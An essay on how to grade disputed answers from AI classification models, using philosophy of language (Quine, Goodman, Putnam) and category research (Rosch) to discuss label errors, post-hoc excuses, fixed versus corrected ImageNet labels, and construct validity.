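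Raatikainen (2001) objects in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* that Putnam confused languages with theories. Two people can share a language that includes the phrase "part of", while one asserts that any two things have a sum and the other denies it. The four extra objects come from that assertion, a substantial and disputed claim, not from the choice of words. Raatikainen more or less agrees that languages and theories have no sharp boundary in general, but points out that the boundary is perfectly clear in formal languages like those in Putnam's example.

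Raatikainen's point is useful for grading even if Putnam is right about metaphysics, because people can state a rule for counting and argue about it. The instructions have to specify whether a model should report one head of broccoli or five florets, since the word "broccoli" doesn't specify which to count.

Putnam's example also shows how easy it is to invent a scheme after seeing the answer. Suppose a model's answer is that the little world contains four objects. Neither logician would agree, but a defender of the model could count the three individuals plus the whole they make up. By choosing which sums to count, the defender could justify any answer from three to seven. If the only reason for a rule is that it yields the model's answer, that answer is no evidence that the model was following the rule.

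### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist finds that speakers accept the word whenever they see a rabbit, and translates it as "rabbit". But anyone who sees a rabbit also sees attached parts of it, so "gavagai" might mean "attached rabbit part". Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at part of it. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) summarises Quine's claim that one can reinterpret a word in this way without much effect on which sentences are true.

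A classification benchmark gives evaluators much the same evidence as the linguist has. If a model answers "rabbit" for every photo that shows a rabbit and for no others, it scores 100%, whether its category covers rabbits or visible parts of rabbits. Evaluators could tell these apart by asking the model to count or outline what it sees.

Quine anticipated the suggestion about counting. It works only if the linguist already knows which foreign words mean "one" and "same", and the linguist can keep either reading of "gavagai" by changing how those words are translated. The philosopher Gareth Evans replied that the way words combine gives further evidence. A brown rabbit with a white tail has a white part, so if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", speakers should accept "white gavagai" when they see such a rabbit. A follower of Quine can still reinterpret "white" as well, to mean "part of a white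 animal".

Whoever wins that argument, the problem is smaller for a model that answers in English, since people read its answers with the ordinary meanings of "one", "same" and "white". A developer who can defend an answer only by reinterpreting those words too is no longer defending what users would take it to mean.

Quine also gave a reason to be lenient. He thought that when someone seems to say something startlingly false, a bad translation is more likely than a very silly speaker. This is good advice about people, but it is weaker for language models, which do make silly mistakes. For example, GPT-4o's ABAB poem didn't rhyme, by the model's own assessment.

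### Why a perfect record isn't enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a category can fit every past case and still be a bad one. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. The evidence so far fits both predictions equally well, so something other than fit has to explain why "green" is the better category.

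Goodman's own explanation was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many predictions, while nobody uses "grue". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, says this solution has attracted surprisingly little attention. A realist would say instead that green things resemble each other and grue things don't. Entrenchment is easier to check than real resemblance, but it favours old categories because they are old. Years of use would count in favour of ImageNet's "canoe" class, even though every validation photo in it shows a kayak.

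A claimed category deserves to be taken seriously only if it also predicts the model's answers to items that nobody used in working it out. Without that test, it is easy to make up an excuse that works like "grue". Suppose a model sees 50 kayaks and 50 rowing boats, and calls 20 of the kayaks and 3 of the rowing boats "canoe". Somebody could define a new category containing exactly those 23 boats, and the model would then have made no mistakes, but the category doesn't predict what the model will call the next boat. The category "open canoe or kayak" predicts that the model will call every kayak "canoe", but the model left out 30 of them.

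### Why do people expect "dog" and not "mammal"?

If somebody points at a dog and asks "What's that?", "mammal" is a true answer but sounds odd. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) explains why. People have a preferred level of detail, the basic level, at which the members of a category share many features with each other but few with neighbouring categories. Chairs have many features in common, but pieces of furniture have few, and kitchen chairs share most of theirs with other chairs. "Dog" is also at the basic level, between "mammal" and "beagle".

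In one experiment, students wrote names under pictures of objects such as guitars, shirts and trees. Of the 1,618 names they gave, 1,595 were at the basic level. For some students, the pictures included two kinds of each object, such as a folk guitar and a classical guitar, so only narrower names would have told all the pictures apart. Those students still gave only 5 narrower names out of 540. Ignorance of the narrower names doesn't explain most of this, because other students made no errors with the broader names and few with the narrower ones, except for fish and some trees.

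A grader that rejects "guitar" for a folk guitar is therefore rejecting the word nearly everyone would use. The experiment doesn't help with "wheel" and "bicycle", though, because Rosch and colleagues left out groups of words related as parts and wholes.

The basic level also depends on who is answering. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied dog experts and bird experts. In their own field, these experts listed almost as many new features for a narrow category such as "robin" as for "bird". They used narrow names as often as basic ones and recognised animals just as quickly at the narrow level. Outside their field, they listed features much as other people do. A benchmark for birdwatchers can reasonably require "robin", but a model can't tailor its answer to birdwatchers unless someone specifies the audience.

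### Six questions for a disputed answer

None of these theories is a grading procedure. The six questions below combine the philosophical arguments with the evidence about graders in a new way, and nobody has yet tested whether they help reviewers agree.

1. Is the output true of the item, in the ordinary sense of its words?
2. How does it relate logically to the label? It may be a synonym, a broader or narrower kind, a part, a whole, or something incompatible with the label.
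3. Did the task ask for that level of detail?
4. Does the model use the category consistently, including on new items?
5. Does the answer serve the purpose of the task?
6. Did the graders fix the rule for accepting such answers before they saw the results?

| Output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Horned viper" for a sidewinder | False, because it names another species. Reject it, even if the stored label contains the same mistake. |
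| "Conifer" for a Norway spruce | True but broader. Accept it if the task asks for the general type of tree. If it asks for the species, record the answer as true but too coarse. |
| A mirror outlined without its frame | A normal reading of "mirror". Accept it unless the instructions include the frame. |
| "Wheel" for a bicycle | True of the photo, but it names a part. Reject it if the task is to name the main object. |
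| "1958" for a full date | True but incomplete. Give full credit if the question asks for the year, but not if it asks for the day. |

A false output fails, whatever the answers to the other questions. But the ordinary sense of a word can vary by country. In British usage "canoe" often includes kayaks, so calling a kayak a canoe may be true in one country and false in another. If the model's other answers consistently fit the British sense, a grader should accept "canoe" for a kayak unless the task was to tell the two boats apart. If they don't, the model has probably made a mistake. Consistency hardly matters for "conifer", which is true of a spruce in any country.

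Demanding perfect consistency from models would be unfair. McCloskey and Glucksberg found in *Natural categories* that people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often change their own answers from one session to the next. A consistency test for models should therefore use clear cases, or compare the models with people on borderline ones.

The instructions and the purpose can also conflict. A form might ask for the species of each tree when the forester who reads it only wants to know how many conifers there are. Answering "conifer" would then serve the purpose but not follow the instructions. A grader should judge answers by the instructions, since every model received the same ones, and the form's writers should change it for the next round.

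The sixth question is the hardest to satisfy, because people often discover a bad rule only by looking at the answers it rejected. They can still change the rule honestly if their reason doesn't depend on which model benefits and they rescore every model. Rosch and colleagues, for example, expected "maple", "trout" and "eagle" to be basic-level names, but had to revise their scheme when they found that "tree", "fish" and "bird" were. The change is convincing because several separate experiments pointed to the same level, including some that didn't involve naming pictures.

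### The case for keeping labels fixed

One good reason to leave a label scheme alone, even when some of its labels are wrong, is that people use scores mainly to compare models. If researchers grade an old model under one set of rules and a new model under another, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models. EVA-02's accuracy on ImageNet varies by more than 11 points between sets of corrected labels, while its lead over EfficientNet-L2 on the original labels is only 1.5 points.

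Some categories are valuable because many people have agreed to use them. Suppose a law treats an electric bike as a moped if its motor helps the rider above 25 km/h. A model that calls such a bike a bicycle may be right in ordinary English but could lead an insurer to issue the wrong policy. Or suppose one hospital records an illness as "pneumonia" and another records it as "chest infection". Both labels are true, but nobody can add up the cases across the two hospitals. Even if the official categories divide illnesses badly, a model that used better ones of its own would make the records harder to use.

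A task can also specify its labels. If a model is told to choose one of 1,000 listed classes and answers with something else, it has failed to follow the instruction. A program that expects one of the listed names may be unable to use the answer, even if it is accurate.

Fixed rules also protect against one-sided corrections. Developers have the strongest incentive to look for grading errors among their own model's failures, but reviewing failures alone can only raise the score, because it misses wrong answers that were marked correct. On ImageNet, such a review would have raised EVA-02's score considerably, but correcting all the labels barely changed it.

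The most serious danger is using models to correct the labels. Suppose two models that learned from similar photos agree on the wrong label for 60 of 1,000 photos, and the benchmark's builders adopt every label on which the two agree. Both models now get credit for those 60 errors, while a third model that names all 60 objects correctly loses 6 percentage points. Checking the new labels against the first two models wouldn't reveal the errors, because both models made them. Having people make the final decision reduces the risk, but some remains if they see the models' suggestions first, as ImageNet's annotators did in the 2026 relabelling.

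### Does the score measure the right ability?

A score has to measure the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists call this construct validity, where the construct is the ability a test is meant to assess. Repeatable scores aren't necessarily valid. A spelling test in very faint print might rank the same pupils in the same order every time, but it would partly measure their eyesight.

ImageNet's original labels have a similar problem if the aim is to measure how well models recognise objects. They tend to favour models such as EVA-02 that have learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, so keeping the labels fixed doesn't make the comparison fair.

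Fixed labels can still be justified, because validity depends on what people claim the score shows. EVA-02's score shows that it agrees with 91% of ImageNet's labels, but is poor evidence that it recognises 91% of objects. In a test of medical record-keeping, using the official categories is part of the skill being tested, so accepting "chest infection" for "pneumonia" would make the test less valid. Lenient grading can also invalidate a test of recognition, for example by accepting "vehicle" when the task is to tell bicycles from motorcycles.

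Benchmark builders can have both comparability and validity if they keep reporting the score on the old labels and publish a corrected score beside it, with a version number. Reviewers correcting the labels should not see any model's answers, and they should check a random sample of items, including ones that every model got right.

The builders can then compare the corrected score with another measure of the same ability. For example, they could show each model pictures of single objects and ask yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this a kayak?", with people checking the answers. If the old labels understated a model's ability, it should do better on these questions than its old score would suggest. If it doesn't, its corrected score may be higher only because the new rules are more lenient.
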